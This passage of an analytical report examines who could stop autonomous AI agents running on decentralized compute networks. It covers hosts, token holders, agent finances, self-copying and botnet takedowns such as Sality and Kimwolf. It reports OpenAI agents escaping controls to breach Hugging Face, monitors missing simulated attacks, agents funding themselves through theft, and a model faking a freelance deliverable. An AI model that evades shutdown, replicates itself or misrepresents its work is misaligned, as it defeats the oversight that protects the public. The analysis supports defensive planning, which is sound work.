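Overclock Labs also has power over some hosts. People who rent out gaming cards through its Homenode programme must accept its *Terms of Service* (2026) and give their name, email address and wallet address. They may not use the service for illegal activity or malware, or permit anyone else to do so. The company reserves the right to review content for compliance and to suspend accounts. It can also remove devices without notice at its sole discretion. That clause appears in a passage about fraudulent or badly performing hardware, so it is less clear that it covers a working machine whose tenant is running something harmful.

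Even if Homenode grows to thousands of machines, all of them will belong to hosts with an account at one company, Overclock Labs. Two parties could stop an agent there, Overclock Labs and the owner of the graphics card it runs on.

Services that sell a model's answers have a different advantage in that they handle the text passing between the agent program and the model. The seller could recognise a fraud in progress, while the owner of a rented machine would see only a busy processor. The seller can also refuse the next request immediately, which leaves the agent program without its next step.

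AkashChat's *Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit malware, spam, impersonation and illegal activity on AkashChat, a chat application that runs models on Akash's hosts. AkashChat reserves the right to review content and suspend accounts, though this doesn't mean that anyone routinely reviews content. But it also accepts anonymous users, whom it limits by internet address, and it keeps private chats only in memory, so a moderator who received a complaint about a private chat the next day would be unable to read it.

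### Four years of moderation plans

Akash's developers can't close the leases of tenants who hold their own keys, but they write the software that hosts use. They have been planning moderation tools for hosts since 2022.

Akash Network's *Content Moderation Working Group* aimed to give hosts control over the applications on their systems. Its first goal was to agree on the problem it was trying to solve. The group met five times between 22 December 2022 and 28 February 2023, and Akash lists no later meeting. Discussion may have continued in the network's standing group on hosts, since that group's remit includes content moderation.

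The work led to a funded project in March 2023, when the team behind Praetor, a program for managing hosts, obtained 165,000 AKT, then worth about $50,000, from the community fund. Akash Network's *Praetor (Provider Client) Funding* promised a moderation interface, a way to ban particular software packages, and an option to refuse chosen wallets, all within five months. Matching code, *feat: content moderation for provider based on deployer address*, would have let a host list the wallet addresses it didn't want to serve. Such a list can stop a tenant from returning with the same wallet, but it can't identify a person or an agent, because anyone can create another wallet.

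Overclock Labs then requested $398,072 to fund the Provider Console, a newer program for hosts, and listed content moderation among the features that would arrive "over time". In December 2024, a formal proposal, AEP-38, *Provider Content Moderation* (Murty, 2024), described a shared database of known offensive applications, sorted by region. Each host could edit the list to fit its own policy, and the Provider Console would check workloads against it. Anil Murty had been one of the working group's five leads, according to Akash Network.

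There is no sign that AEP-38 has shipped. It was still a draft in July 2026, and its text had not changed for a year. The November 2026 edition of the host manual describes no such tool. In mid-2026, Overclock Labs' *AEP Support Services* (2026) listed confidential computing, notice periods and host verification as newly in production, but didn't mention moderation. The proposal's estimated completion date is 31 December 2026, but Akash Network (2024) gives the same date for an unrelated draft on payments to hosts, which suggests that the date is a placeholder.

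The stated motive for AEP-38 is to protect hosts and their brands from reputational damage, and a network that wants business customers has good reason to care about that. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that Akash's developers oppose moderation. But in the same period they finished a rule that delays removals and a feature that hides workloads from hosts. Customers who pay for reliability and privacy have evidently influenced the schedule more than people who might complain about a tenant.

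Even a finished AEP-38 wouldn't let anyone remove an agent from the whole network, because each host would decide what to block, and a host that wanted the income could block nothing. Like any list of program names, the database would record which applications were offensive, but not which copies of a general-purpose agent were misbehaving.

The developers might gain more influence through verification. To rank above Permissionless, a host must run an officially signed release of Akash's software, and it can lose its rank for running a modified one. If a future release included moderation, ranked hosts would have a reason to install it. Token holders, who control the list of valid signing keys, could revoke the key that signed older releases to pressure hosts to upgrade. Nobody has proposed using the keys this way, and Permissionless hosts could ignore the change.

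### What token holders can decide

Token holders can see what the ledger records, including wallets, payments and leases, but not what an agent is doing. Their votes change the rules for everyone and usually take days.

Token holders have already changed how quickly a host can remove a workload. They voted on a software upgrade, whose text Polkachu reproduces, that introduced notice periods because sudden closures disrupted tenants. They also set the shortest and longest notice periods a host may agree to. If long periods ever protected a harmful agent, token holders could vote to shorten them for new leases.

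They can also punish hosts. A host at one of the three highest levels deposits AKT as a bond, and a vote can take some of it away. But the scheme provides this penalty for hosts that misrepresent their hardware or break their service promises, and a host could knowingly keep a harmful agent running without doing either.

Votes against a named party can be much milder. Valopers (2023) lists a February 2023 proposal for token holders to censure Allnodes, a company that runs validators for other people, over practices described in the proposal as insecure. Censure meant formal criticism, so passing the proposal wouldn't have switched anything off.

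Users of other networks disagree about whether a vote should remove content at all. The Internet Computer is a blockchain that runs applications on independently owned machines. In the forum thread *Upcoming proposal and discussion on content moderation*, one participant wanted the network to follow local law wherever its machines were, and to disable the worst material before hearing appeals. Another called this censorship and said it was ridiculous. People who join a network because nobody can censor it are likely to resist a vote to remove an agent, even when the case for removal is good.

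### Complaints through the supplier

A victim of an attack may know only the internet address it came from. That is often enough to start a complaint, because internet addresses belong to companies that can pass the complaint on.

SolidVPS's *My service was suspended due to an abuse claim* describes the usual route among ordinary server companies. A supplier or an outsider complains to SolidVPS, which forwards the complaint to its customer. If the customer doesn't reply within 24 hours, SolidVPS's system automatically suspends the server. Advin Servers (2026) also allows 24 hours, but may suspend an account at once if it notices suspicious activity. Advin says its agreement with the firms that lend it internet addresses requires it to act within a certain time.

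A decentralized host that rents its connection or addresses probably faces similar terms. If so, a complaint can reach the host through its provider, without help from anyone on the network. The host would find this harder to ignore than a stranger's complaint, because the provider can back its deadline with a credible threat.

The supplier usually can't tell which of the host's tenants caused the trouble. It can disconnect the whole machine, including the innocent tenants, or tell the host to deal with the problem. The risk of disconnection gives a host with many customers a strong incentive to find the culprit. Complaining to the supplier works best against agents that attack other computers directly. Someone cheated by an agent through a messaging app learns the agent's account name on the app and would do better to complain to the app's owner.

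Suppliers sometimes cut off customers in prominent cases. Goodman, writing in the *European Journal of Law and Technology*, describes how Cloudflare, which shields websites from attack, stopped serving Kiwi Farms, a forum linked to death threats. Campaigners then flooded the unprotected site with traffic, which knocked it offline until it found another provider. Cloudflare's chief executive called the decision extraordinary, but Goodman points out that the company had done the same to other websites. The case involves a forum, not an AI agent, but it shows that a supplier can quickly make a service unavailable and that the effect may last only until another supplier steps in.

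### When the host can't look inside

Confidential computing encrypts a workload while it runs, so the host can switch the workload off but cannot read it to check a complaint. The host can still see the tenant's wallet and payments, how busy the machine is, and how much data goes in and out.

Suppose a host receives 100 complaints about different tenants and 20 of them are true. If the host could inspect the workloads perfectly, it would remove the 20 harmful ones and keep the other 80. If it can't inspect them or tell them apart from the outside, it can either remove all 100, which punishes 80 innocent tenants, or keep all 100, which leaves 20 harmful workloads running. In practice, signs visible from the outside will help with some complaints. A sudden flood of connections to thousands of addresses looks much more like an attack than like someone's email assistant, but a slow fraud might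 look the same as honest work.

Hosts that can't check complaints are also easier to manipulate. A competitor, or a government that dislikes an AI agent that publishes news, could send a false complaint and hope that the host removes the tenant to be safe. A host that learns to distrust complaints may then ignore a true one. The evidence in a complaint therefore matters more when encryption prevents the host from inspecting the workload. For example, a bank could give the host records of stolen payments, matched to times when the machine was active.

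The tenant could help show its innocence through attestation, a signed statement from the processor that can prove which program is running. A host could ask for this proof before deciding whether to stop the workload. The proof may be enough if the program has one fixed task. It is much less useful for an agent, because it identifies the program but does not show whether the agent has since received a criminal instruction.

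Akash treats encryption as optional and separate from a host's rank. A Trusted host, with an audited data centre and a one-hour reply time, may offer workloads that it can't inspect, while a Permissionless host may be able to read everything its tenants do. In that case, the Trusted host would be easier to contact about a harmful agent but would find it harder to confirm the complaint.

### Who holds the power elsewhere

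Decentralized and ordinary services divide the power to stop a workload in several ways, and many networks that use independent hosts still have a company between the hosts and the customers. Some hosts' machines on io.net use login tokens that expire after a year, and io.net's *Overview* warns that expiry can take these machines offline. The tokens are for security, not moderation, but they show that io.net's hosts depend on a central login system. TensorDock, a GPU marketplace, has separate contracts for tenants and hosts. OctaSpace's *Terms & Conditions* bind both sides of its peer-to-peer network, and the same account can rent and supply machines.

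AR.IO provides access to files on a permanent storage network called Arweave through servers called gateways. AR.IO's *Content Moderation* says that each gateway's operator may block any content, but that removing data from the whole network is practically impossible. It adds that a gateway with an overly strict policy may be less likely to earn rewards. Akash's completion rate could have a similar effect on hosts that often remove tenants.

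| Who holds the power | Where | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Each host | Akash, for tenants with their own keys | End leases on its own machines, after any agreed notice |
| Company, through customer accounts | Akash's website; AkashChat | Close a customer's leases; suspend a user |
| Company, through host accounts | Homenode; io.net | Suspend a host or remove its device; withhold a valid login |
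| Company with contracts on both sides | TensorDock; OctaSpace | Hold tenants and hosts to its terms |
| Each gateway | AR.IO | Refuse to deliver a file, which stays in storage |
| Server company, under pressure from suppliers | Advin Servers; SolidVPS | Suspend a server, usually after 24 hours without a reply |

A company's written terms show what it has reserved the right to do, but not how many people it employs to read complaints or how often it acts on them.

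### Few recorded removals

Documented cases of a decentralized compute network removing a tenant for abuse are very hard to find, and so are cases of a host refusing a justified request. No known case of either involves an AI agent. The closest examples are Akash's automatic closure of free trials, which happens regardless of the tenant's conduct, and Cloudflare's treatment of Kiwi Farms, which happened on the ordinary internet.

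Some communities have discussed the problem without solving it. Users on the forum of ThreeFold, a grid of independently owned servers, asked who would remove an illegal drug or gun shop, and who would protect harmless content that an autocratic government disliked. One participant in *What will happen if somebody will try to host illegal content* noted that ordinary cloud companies have terms and tools for removing illegal workloads. Another later wrote that the discussion had ended "without any meaningful results" and that the group's draft document wasn't ready to show a lawyer.

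The lack of known removals for abuse is weak evidence that hosts tolerate it, because a removal on Akash would leave almost no public trace. If abuse had led hosts to end one in every thousand of the 43,540 leases created in the first quarter of 2026, the ledger would have recorded about 44 removals under codes that also cover ordinary closures. Neither the host nor the tenant would have had much reason to publicise them.

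It is equally weak evidence that hosts would act on a serious complaint about an agent, since most of them may never have received one. Akash could add a reason code for abuse, so that future removals could be counted and excluded from the completion rate. But the ledger is public and permanent, so a host's mistaken accusation would stay attached to the tenant's wallet.

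## Whether agents can pay for and copy themselves

Hosts on these networks have little reason to remove an agent that pays on time, so whether an agent can keep running depends heavily on money. The money can come from the agent's earnings, gifts, or a reserve that somebody set aside for it.

### What an agent costs to run

Qu and colleagues express the condition for an agent to support itself as an inequality, in which every term covers the same period, such as a day:

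expected revenue ≥ model calls + outside tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

Expected revenue is an average over good and bad days, so an agent can meet the condition and still run out of money. Suppose it spends $50 a day and earns $3,000 on the 30th of each month. It earns twice what it spends, but it needs about $1,450 in reserve to keep running until it is paid. On Akash, its software would stop as soon as its escrow account was empty.

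Running the model is usually an agent's largest cost. An agent that runs its own copy of a trillion-parameter open-weight model needs about eight H100 GPUs. SemiAnalysis found that one-year contracts in March 2026 cost $2.35 an hour per H100, which comes to $451 a day for eight, or about $165,000 over the year. Five months earlier the same eight cost $326 a day, so an agent that could only just afford them in October could not have afforded a new contract in March. SemiAnalysis adds that sellers could now negotiate longer contracts and larger advance payments, which are easier for a company with a bank loan than for an agent that has only the money in its wallet.

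Most agents would do better to buy a model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Franzen reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic's cheaper model, Opus 5.5, costs half as much. For both models, rereading cached text, which the model has recently processed, costs only $0.20 per million tokens.

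The table applies these prices to the watching agent (1.44 million tokens a day) and the programming agent (about 58 million) from the AkashML example. It assumes that 95% of the tokens are input and, in the last column, that 90% of the input is cached.

| Source of the model | Watching agent, per day | Programming agent, per day | Programming agent with caching, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rented H100s | $451 | $451 | $451 |
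| Fable 5.2, by the token | $14 | $553 | $180 |
| Opus 5.5, by the token | $7 | $276 | $95 |

Renting eight H100s makes financial sense only for a very busy agent or a group of agents that share them. SemiAnalysis paid an average of about $5 per million tokens for its own use of AI. At that price, $451 buys 90 million tokens, enough for about 60 watching agents. But no developer can cut off an agent that runs open weights on rented machines, an advantage the table leaves out.

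An agent can also run its own model for much less if a small one is good enough. At Akash's average price of 16 cents an hour, an RTX 3090, which can hold a 30-billion-parameter model, costs under $4 a day. Staying online is therefore cheap, and the harder part is earning even that much with a small model.

Failed attempts can cost more than a model's listed price suggests. Franzen reports results from FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether an AI's changes to real software are good enough to adopt. Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 a task at its "High" effort setting, while Opus 5.5, at half the price per token, cost $12.82 for almost the same score. Fable's maximum setting cost $44.70 and scored lower than the setting just below it. An agent that managed its own budget could therefore lose money by choosing the model with the lower price per token, or by running a good model at too high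 an effort setting.

### Freelance work

The best evidence on whether agents can earn money comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test that Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built from real freelance jobs. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from the freelance website Upwork, including animation, architecture, data analysis and audio editing. The original freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project. The median price was $200, and a few large projects raised the average to $632.60.

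An agent receives the client's instructions and files and must produce the finished work. Three trained reviewers then compare the result with what the freelancer delivered and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's figures for November, cited in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), were 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score therefore rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year.

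These scores allow a rough test of the break-even condition. If clients pay only for acceptable work, an agent's expected payment for an average project is its success rate times $632.60. The testers capped each agent's spending per project, and the November rows below assume that the July caps still applied.

| Agent | Success rate | Expected payment | Spending cap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
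| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | $16 | $30 | –$14 |
| Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 | +$3 |
| Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 | –$50 |
| Opus 5.5, November 2026 | 21.3% | $135 | $50 | +$85 |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | $261 | $150 | +$111 |

By this measure, freelance work went from a clear loss to a possible profit during 2026, but the profit comes from large projects. On a $200 project, Fable 5.2 would receive an average of $83 and spend up to $150, while Opus 5.5 would receive an average of $43 and spend up to $50. Agents probably spend less than the cap on small projects, so the real losses would be smaller. The calculation also assumes that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheaper ones, which is plausible because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates didn't fall on projects that had taken people longer.

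Scale Labs publishes an estimate of how much money an agent would save a client, but it doesn't show whether the agent could support itself. The estimate counts a failed project as a saving of zero and ignores what the agent spent on it, which a self-supporting agent would have to pay. Qu and colleagues are right to ask for tests that measure income and costs together.

### Why a good score may not become an income

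An agent would first have to get the work. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve talking to the client, and its agents don't have to find clients, agree a price or collect payment. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could do a whole job. Freelance websites also tend to check workers' identities and pay into bank accounts, which are obstacles for an agent with only a cryptocurrency wallet. The agent can avoid both if the client is willing to pay in cryptocurrency. But Allen and colleagues note that cryptocurrency is little used for ordinary payments, and that its supporters still have to provide numbers demonstrating its advantages for agents.

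Poor work would also damage an agent's reputation. Fable 5.2 would disappoint almost six clients in ten, and a freelancer with that record would soon have no clients. An agent could deliver only its good work and refund everyone else, but it would have to know which work was good. When the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human reviewers, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans accepted 6.25%. The humans had therefore rejected at least 65% of the projects the judge approved. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D but faked the picture with an image generator, a shortcut that would lead a client to demand a refund.

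Tests on ordinary office work give similar results. Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and the leading models earned an average of 65% of the available marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A later round included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. An employer can still get a lot of value from work that is two-thirds right because somebody can fix the rest, but a self-supporting agent has nobody to do that.

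Competition would also reduce the profit. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, including freelancers who have verified accounts, talk to clients and correct the model's mistakes before clients see them. If many freelancers do this, prices for the work will fall towards the cost of running the model. Qu and colleagues expect self-sovereign agents to push down pay for standardised online work. That would also lower the agents' own income.

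The agents with the highest scores are also the easiest to cut off, because they use closed models. Their scores are not evidence of what an agent on open weights could earn.

### Blogging and trading

The clearest report of an agent earning money by itself is a 2025 LinkedIn post by a developer, Luis Benavides, which Qu and colleagues cite. He said his agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week.

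An income of $29 a day would cover the cheap model that Qu and colleagues mention, which costs about a dollar an hour, and leave $5 a day for everything else. It would cover only 6% of the daily cost of eight H100s. One week is too short to show that the income would last. The money came through a platform that could close the account, and readers might lose interest in a site that publishes 2,000 posts a week, or search engines might rank it lower.

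Trading is attractive in theory because it needs no clients. Qu and colleagues list several projects in which AI agents trade shares or cryptocurrency, but give no profit figures for any of them. A trading agent also needs capital, which someone would have to supply and a run of losses could use up. If the agent made 10% a year after fees, it would need about $88,000 to cover running costs of a dollar an hour, and $1.6 million to cover eight H100s. An agent with steady returns of 10% would be doing well, since many of the traders on the other side would have access to the same models.

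### Truth Terminal and Spore.fun

The agents best known for having their own money got it from people who found them interesting. Truth Terminal, the artist Andy Ayrey's chatbot, received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen in 2024. Later that year it promoted GOAT, a joke cryptocurrency that a stranger had created, and became rich when fans bought the token and the chatbot's holdings rose in value. Qu and colleagues cite an October 2025 BBC article whose headline describes it as a crypto millionaire fighting to become a person.

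Truth Terminal had enough money to pay for its own computing, but Ayrey, who ran it, could still have switched it off, and the social-media platform where it found its audience could have closed its account. Neither had much reason to do so. The GOAT token lost most of its value in early 2025, so an agent that relied on it for a steady income would have struggled to pay for its computing.

Spore.fun went further by letting agents produce successors. It began in 2024 on protected hardware from Phala, a decentralized cloud project, and its agents raised money by issuing their own tokens. The people who bought those tokens were in effect sponsoring the agents. The agents also needed Phala's servers, access to a model and an audience on Twitter.

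These agents could still be stopped despite the protected hardware, because under the team's rule a server would drop any agent whose market value fell for two weeks. The rule resembles the break-even condition, but it is based on investor demand for the agent instead of whether the agent covers its costs. Even a useful agent could therefore be shut down if investors lost interest in its token, while an agent with a popular token could keep running without doing any useful work.

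Qu and colleagues judge that agents of this kind "remain economically and adaptively limited", because most have one source of income, typically joke tokens, and a platform can cut off that income by changing its rules. The two projects show that an agent can hold money and that people will give it some. They are poor evidence that an agent can earn enough to support itself, and they hardly test whether one could survive after its creators turned against it.

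### Whether agents can copy themselves

To copy itself, an agent that runs on open weights needs a second machine, a way to pay for it, and a working copy of its program, memory and keys, but it doesn't need to steal a model.

In *RepliBench*, a 2025 test by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, the models succeeded at many of the component tasks but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

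That result is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts has about an even chance of at least one success in ten. A complete copy also requires every step to work. If there are ten steps, an agent that completes each one 90% of the time finishes the whole process in only 35% of attempts, while an agent that completes each one 99% of the time finishes in 90%. A fairly small improvement in reliability can therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Agents can also retry a failed step, although some failures cost money or alert somebody.

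Allen and colleagues still described much the same pattern in August 2026, but the tests they discuss may well be of older models. Current models are probably better at copying themselves than those of early 2025. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on freelance projects, has risen from 2.5% to 41.3% since October 2025. Freelance projects and self-copying are different tasks, but both require an agent to finish long pieces of work without help.

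Whether identity checks stop an agent depends on the seller as well as the model. Even a weak model can rent compute on a permissionless network that doesn't require a passport, but if a seller does require one, a better model might still fail to produce a genuine passport.

Copying also costs money. If all the copies draw on one reserve and each spends more than it earns, the reserve lasts for:

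days = reserve ÷ (number of copies × daily loss per copy)

With $10,000 and no income, one agent that costs $24 a day can run for 417 days, and five can run for 83. Copies protect an agent against losing a machine, but the money runs out sooner unless each new copy earns enough to cover its own costs. That is hard when the copies do the same work. For example, five agents selling similar blog posts to the same readers are unlikely to earn five times as much as one.

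An agent that makes even a small profit could pay for copies of itself. If each copy earned $29 a day and spent $24, its $5 daily profit would cover another copy's first day in about five days. The number of copies could keep growing for as long as there was enough work for them all.

### Who could stop the agents that breached Hugging Face

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped their intended controls and worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models. The agents were not running independently on other people's computers, though the incident can easily give that impression.

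OpenAI's response suggests that the models were running on machines it controlled. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI now uses an AI monitor that reads the models' written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That would be possible only if OpenAI could see the models' reasoning and stop them while they prepared.

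Hugging Face was in a weaker position. It could fix the vulnerabilities in its own systems, but it couldn't switch off models on somebody else's computers.

OpenAI was paying for these agents' computing, so they didn't have to find a host, pass an identity check or earn anything. Detection failed, and better monitoring may not always fix that. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, it missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

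The incident adds little to the evidence that an agent can survive on a decentralized network, but it does show that an agent can do some kinds of harm without surviving for long. An agent that can break into a company in a day or two needs to pay for computing only for that long, which costs less than $1,000 even on eight H100s.

### Agents that people support and agents that nobody wants

An agent with supporters doesn't need to earn money. If it costs $1 an hour to run, it needs about $730 a month, which 73 people could cover by giving $10 each. They might give because they enjoy the agent, believe in what it does, or hope its token will rise in price. Some might restart it on another machine if a host removed it. An agent like this can last a long time with very little ability, because people do the difficult parts.

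An agent that everyone wanted to stop would get none of this help. Its clients would stop paying if they knew what it was, and the companies selling it inference would cancel its access. It also couldn't make money the way Truth Terminal did, because that depended on being famous. It could work under a false identity, but every client, payment and account would give someone another chance to discover what it was.

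Most harmful agents would probably be somewhere in between. The public might want an agent shut down while its host doesn't know or care what it is doing and a few backers are pleased with it. A criminal who makes money from an agent, for example, has a strong reason to pay its bills.

Qu and colleagues warn that crime could also replace honest income. A single theft of $10,000 would run a cheap agent for more than a year, with no need for satisfied clients or a good reputation. The break-even condition, a serious obstacle for an agent that works honestly, is therefore a much smaller one for an agent that steals, although each theft gives someone a reason to look for it.

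## Whether takedowns can keep pace with copying

An agent that can pay for several machines can survive losing some of them. The condition that Qu and colleagues set for a line of copies to persist can be written as:

rate of new copies > rate of takedowns

Only copies that start up and work count as new, so one that crashes at launch or can't reach a model doesn't count.

The condition correctly describes averages, but not how likely a particular line of copies is to survive or how quickly defenders would have to act. A birth-and-death model, which biologists use for small populations, helps estimate both.

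### A worked example

The rates in this example are purely illustrative and don't come from Qu and colleagues. Suppose each copy starts 0.2 new copies a day, or one every five days. That is roughly the pace a cheap agent could afford on a profit of $5 a day. Suppose also that each copy faces a removal rate of 0.1 a day, so that it lasts ten days on average. Starting from one copy:

expected number of copies = e^((0.2 − 0.1) × days)

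After 30 days, the number of copies has grown by a factor of e³, or about 20. It doubles roughly every week, so if an investigation takes a week longer, there are about twice as many copies to deal with.

The average hides a great deal of luck, because the first copy may disappear before it has made another. Let *q* be the chance that a line starting from one copy eventually dies out. One time in three (0.1 ÷ 0.3), the first thing that happens is a removal, and the line ends. Two times in three the copy makes another, and then the lines from both copies have to die out, which has a chance of *q*². So:

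*q* = 1/3 + (2/3 × *q*²)

The solutions are 1 and 1/2, and the smaller one applies when copying is faster than removal. So a line that starts from one copy dies out half the time, even though it meets the condition for persisting. A line that starts from ten copies dies out only if all ten branches do, which has a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

Nearly all the lines that die out do so early. By day 30, 49% of the lines that started with a single copy have died out, and the survivors average 39 copies each. One line in 20 has more than 90 copies. Defenders do best by acting at the very start, because each extra copy halves the chance that a line will die out on its own.

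If the two rates are swapped, the line is certain to die out eventually. Starting from ten copies, an average of 0.5 would remain after 30 days, with a 23% chance that at least one was still running.

### What the model leaves out

Several of the model's omissions make the agent look stronger than it would be. The most obvious is that available machines run out. *Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 study by Moore, Shannon and colleagues of computer worms (programs that copy themselves across a network), uses a model in which growth slows as fewer uninfected computers remain. Akash had 130 idle GPUs in June 2026. If each could hold a copy, a line growing at the example's rates would fill them in about seven weeks.

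The limit is much tighter for an agent that runs its own trillion-parameter model, because Akash's idle data-centre cards could hold perhaps two to four copies. That is too few for the agent to rely on having many copies to survive. With room for four, and all four running at the start, the agent and its successors would last 86 days on average before random losses left no copies. With room for two, they would last 25 days on average.

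The model also assumes that defenders remove copies one at a time, but copies often share a provider, a payment method or a software flaw. Suppose ten copies spend from one wallet, and defenders have a 1% chance each day of freezing or emptying it. The whole line of copies then has about a one in four chance of stopping within a month, compared with a one in a thousand chance of ever dying out through separate removals. Starting with a hundred copies wouldn't lower the one in four chance if they all shared that wallet.

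Moore and colleagues compare two methods of blocking worms that differ in much the same way. Defenders can block infected computers by their internet addresses, but they must keep adding addresses as the worm spreads. If they instead block a recognisable piece of the worm's code, one update covers any number of infected computers, provided the code doesn't change.

Finding one copy can also help an investigator find others. If the copies exchange messages, the investigator can use those messages to look for the rest. If they pay from one wallet, Akash's public ledger shows all their leases. Separate wallets hide this connection, but the payments that first funded those wallets may reveal it.

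The model also omits factors that would help the agent. In the model, each copy faces the same daily risk of removal however many copies exist, but real investigators can handle only a limited number of cases. If each copy makes 0.2 new ones a day, a team that removes five a day can quickly eliminate ten copies, but once there are more than 25, new copies appear faster than the team can remove them.

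A richer agent wouldn't have to wait five days for each copy either. Starting a lease takes minutes, so it could replace each lost copy almost immediately until its money ran out. Renting 130 older gaming cards at 16 cents an hour each would cost about $500 a day, so $10,000 would last 20 days, although not every idle card is that cheap and many hosts might not bid.

The model treats extinction as final, but anyone who has saved the agent's software, memory and keys can start it again. It also keeps both rates constant, but an agent that adapts might learn which hosts don't take it down.

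The omitted factors that help defenders probably matter more for an agent with a large model, because it has few places to run. For a small, well-funded agent, the outcome depends mainly on whether its copies share something defenders can take away.

### The takedown of Sality

Botnets are the closest precedent, because defenders have spent decades trying to remove software that spreads across computers they don't control. Most botnets take orders from a central server, but in later versions of Sality, a botnet first seen in 2003, infected machines passed instructions directly to one another. The malware also attached itself to other programs, so it kept spreading without its operator's help.

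Europol, the European Union's police agency, said in a statement reported by Cybersecurity Dive that removing parts of such a network needn't bring down the rest. The operation that finally worked took place on 31 August 2026. It was the culmination of police work dating back to 2017, according to *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026).

*Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how CrowdStrike, the security company that published it, carried out the technical part of the Sality takedown. Each infected machine kept a list of "super peers", publicly reachable machines that relayed instructions, and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online. The infected machines accepted any computer that responded correctly, without checking its identity, so CrowdStrike could join the network, make them drop the real super peers from their lists, and put its own computers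 there instead. The operator then had no way to reach the infected machines.

Sality's operator couldn't fix the weakness because an updated version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files, which would have split the botnet instead of upgrading it. Every machine had the same permanent flaw, so defenders didn't have to clean them one by one. Sality is a real example of the shared weakness in the model, although the flaw took years to exploit.

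The operation also required many organizations to cooperate. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* credits agencies in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, two European bodies, CrowdStrike and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation. Police in the four countries also acted against web domains from which infected machines downloaded more malware.

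Sality peaked at one million devices, according to Techzine's *Police take down 23-year-old Sality botnet*. Kapko reports that it infected more than 11 million devices, but Techzine gives 11 million as the number of internet addresses linked to it over 23 years, and one device can have many addresses over time. CrowdStrike counted just over 15,000 devices at the end, so the botnet had shrunk by about 98% before the takedown. The takedown is therefore weak evidence that defenders could have stopped Sality at its peak.

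No one had reported Sality's return in early September, but that was only days after the operation. Martin (2026) notes in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* that the operator was still at large and might try to rebuild.

### Botnets that adapted

After a partial takedown, a botnet's operators can fix the weakness it exposed. For example, Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of hijacked Android TV boxes, had about 1.8 million devices in December 2025. The devices found their command server through ordinary web domains, which unknown parties took down at least three times that month, according to TechRadar's *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million devices*. Kimwolf's developers responded by listing the server's address in the Ethereum Name Service, a directory on a blockchain, where no domain company can remove it.

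A much larger operation followed on 19 March 2026, against four botnets, including Kimwolf, with more than three million devices in total. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes simultaneous action in the United States, Canada and Germany, and thanks 20 companies and other private organisations for their help. Canadian police had a suspect, and a man accused of running Kimwolf was under arrest by May.

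But a new version had already been running since February, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*. The new version tries five public services to look up the address on the blockchain, and if they all fail, it uses Tor, a network that hides where a server is. Researchers don't know whether the original developers or someone else made it.

CyberScoop points out that no company can be ordered to remove the blockchain record. But the botnet also needs servers, and researchers traced several to a network registered in Saint Petersburg. The network's operator could disconnect them. The remaining obstacle is getting a Russian company or court to cooperate, which would be just as hard without a blockchain.

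A blockchain also failed to protect Glassworm, a botnet that had targeted software developers since at least early 2025. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) lists four ways that infected machines received instructions: notes attached to transactions on the Solana blockchain, a file-sharing network, event titles in Google Calendar, and ordinary rented servers. Cutting one would have left the other three, so CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver disrupted all four at once on 26 May 2026. Infected machines could then no longer receive instructions. Shutting down an agent with several model providers and several wallets might also require cutting off all of them at once.

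A botnet with a company behind it can be taken down much faster, even if it is far larger. On 19 June 2026, three security firms linked Popa, a botnet of at least two million devices, to NetNut, a business that sold access to home internet connections. About two weeks later, the FBI seized hundreds of the associated domains (Krebs, 2026, *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*). Investigators may have started well before the firms published, so two weeks is a minimum. Popa had more than 130 times as many machines as Sality did at the end, so having a company to act against seems to matter more than the number of machines.

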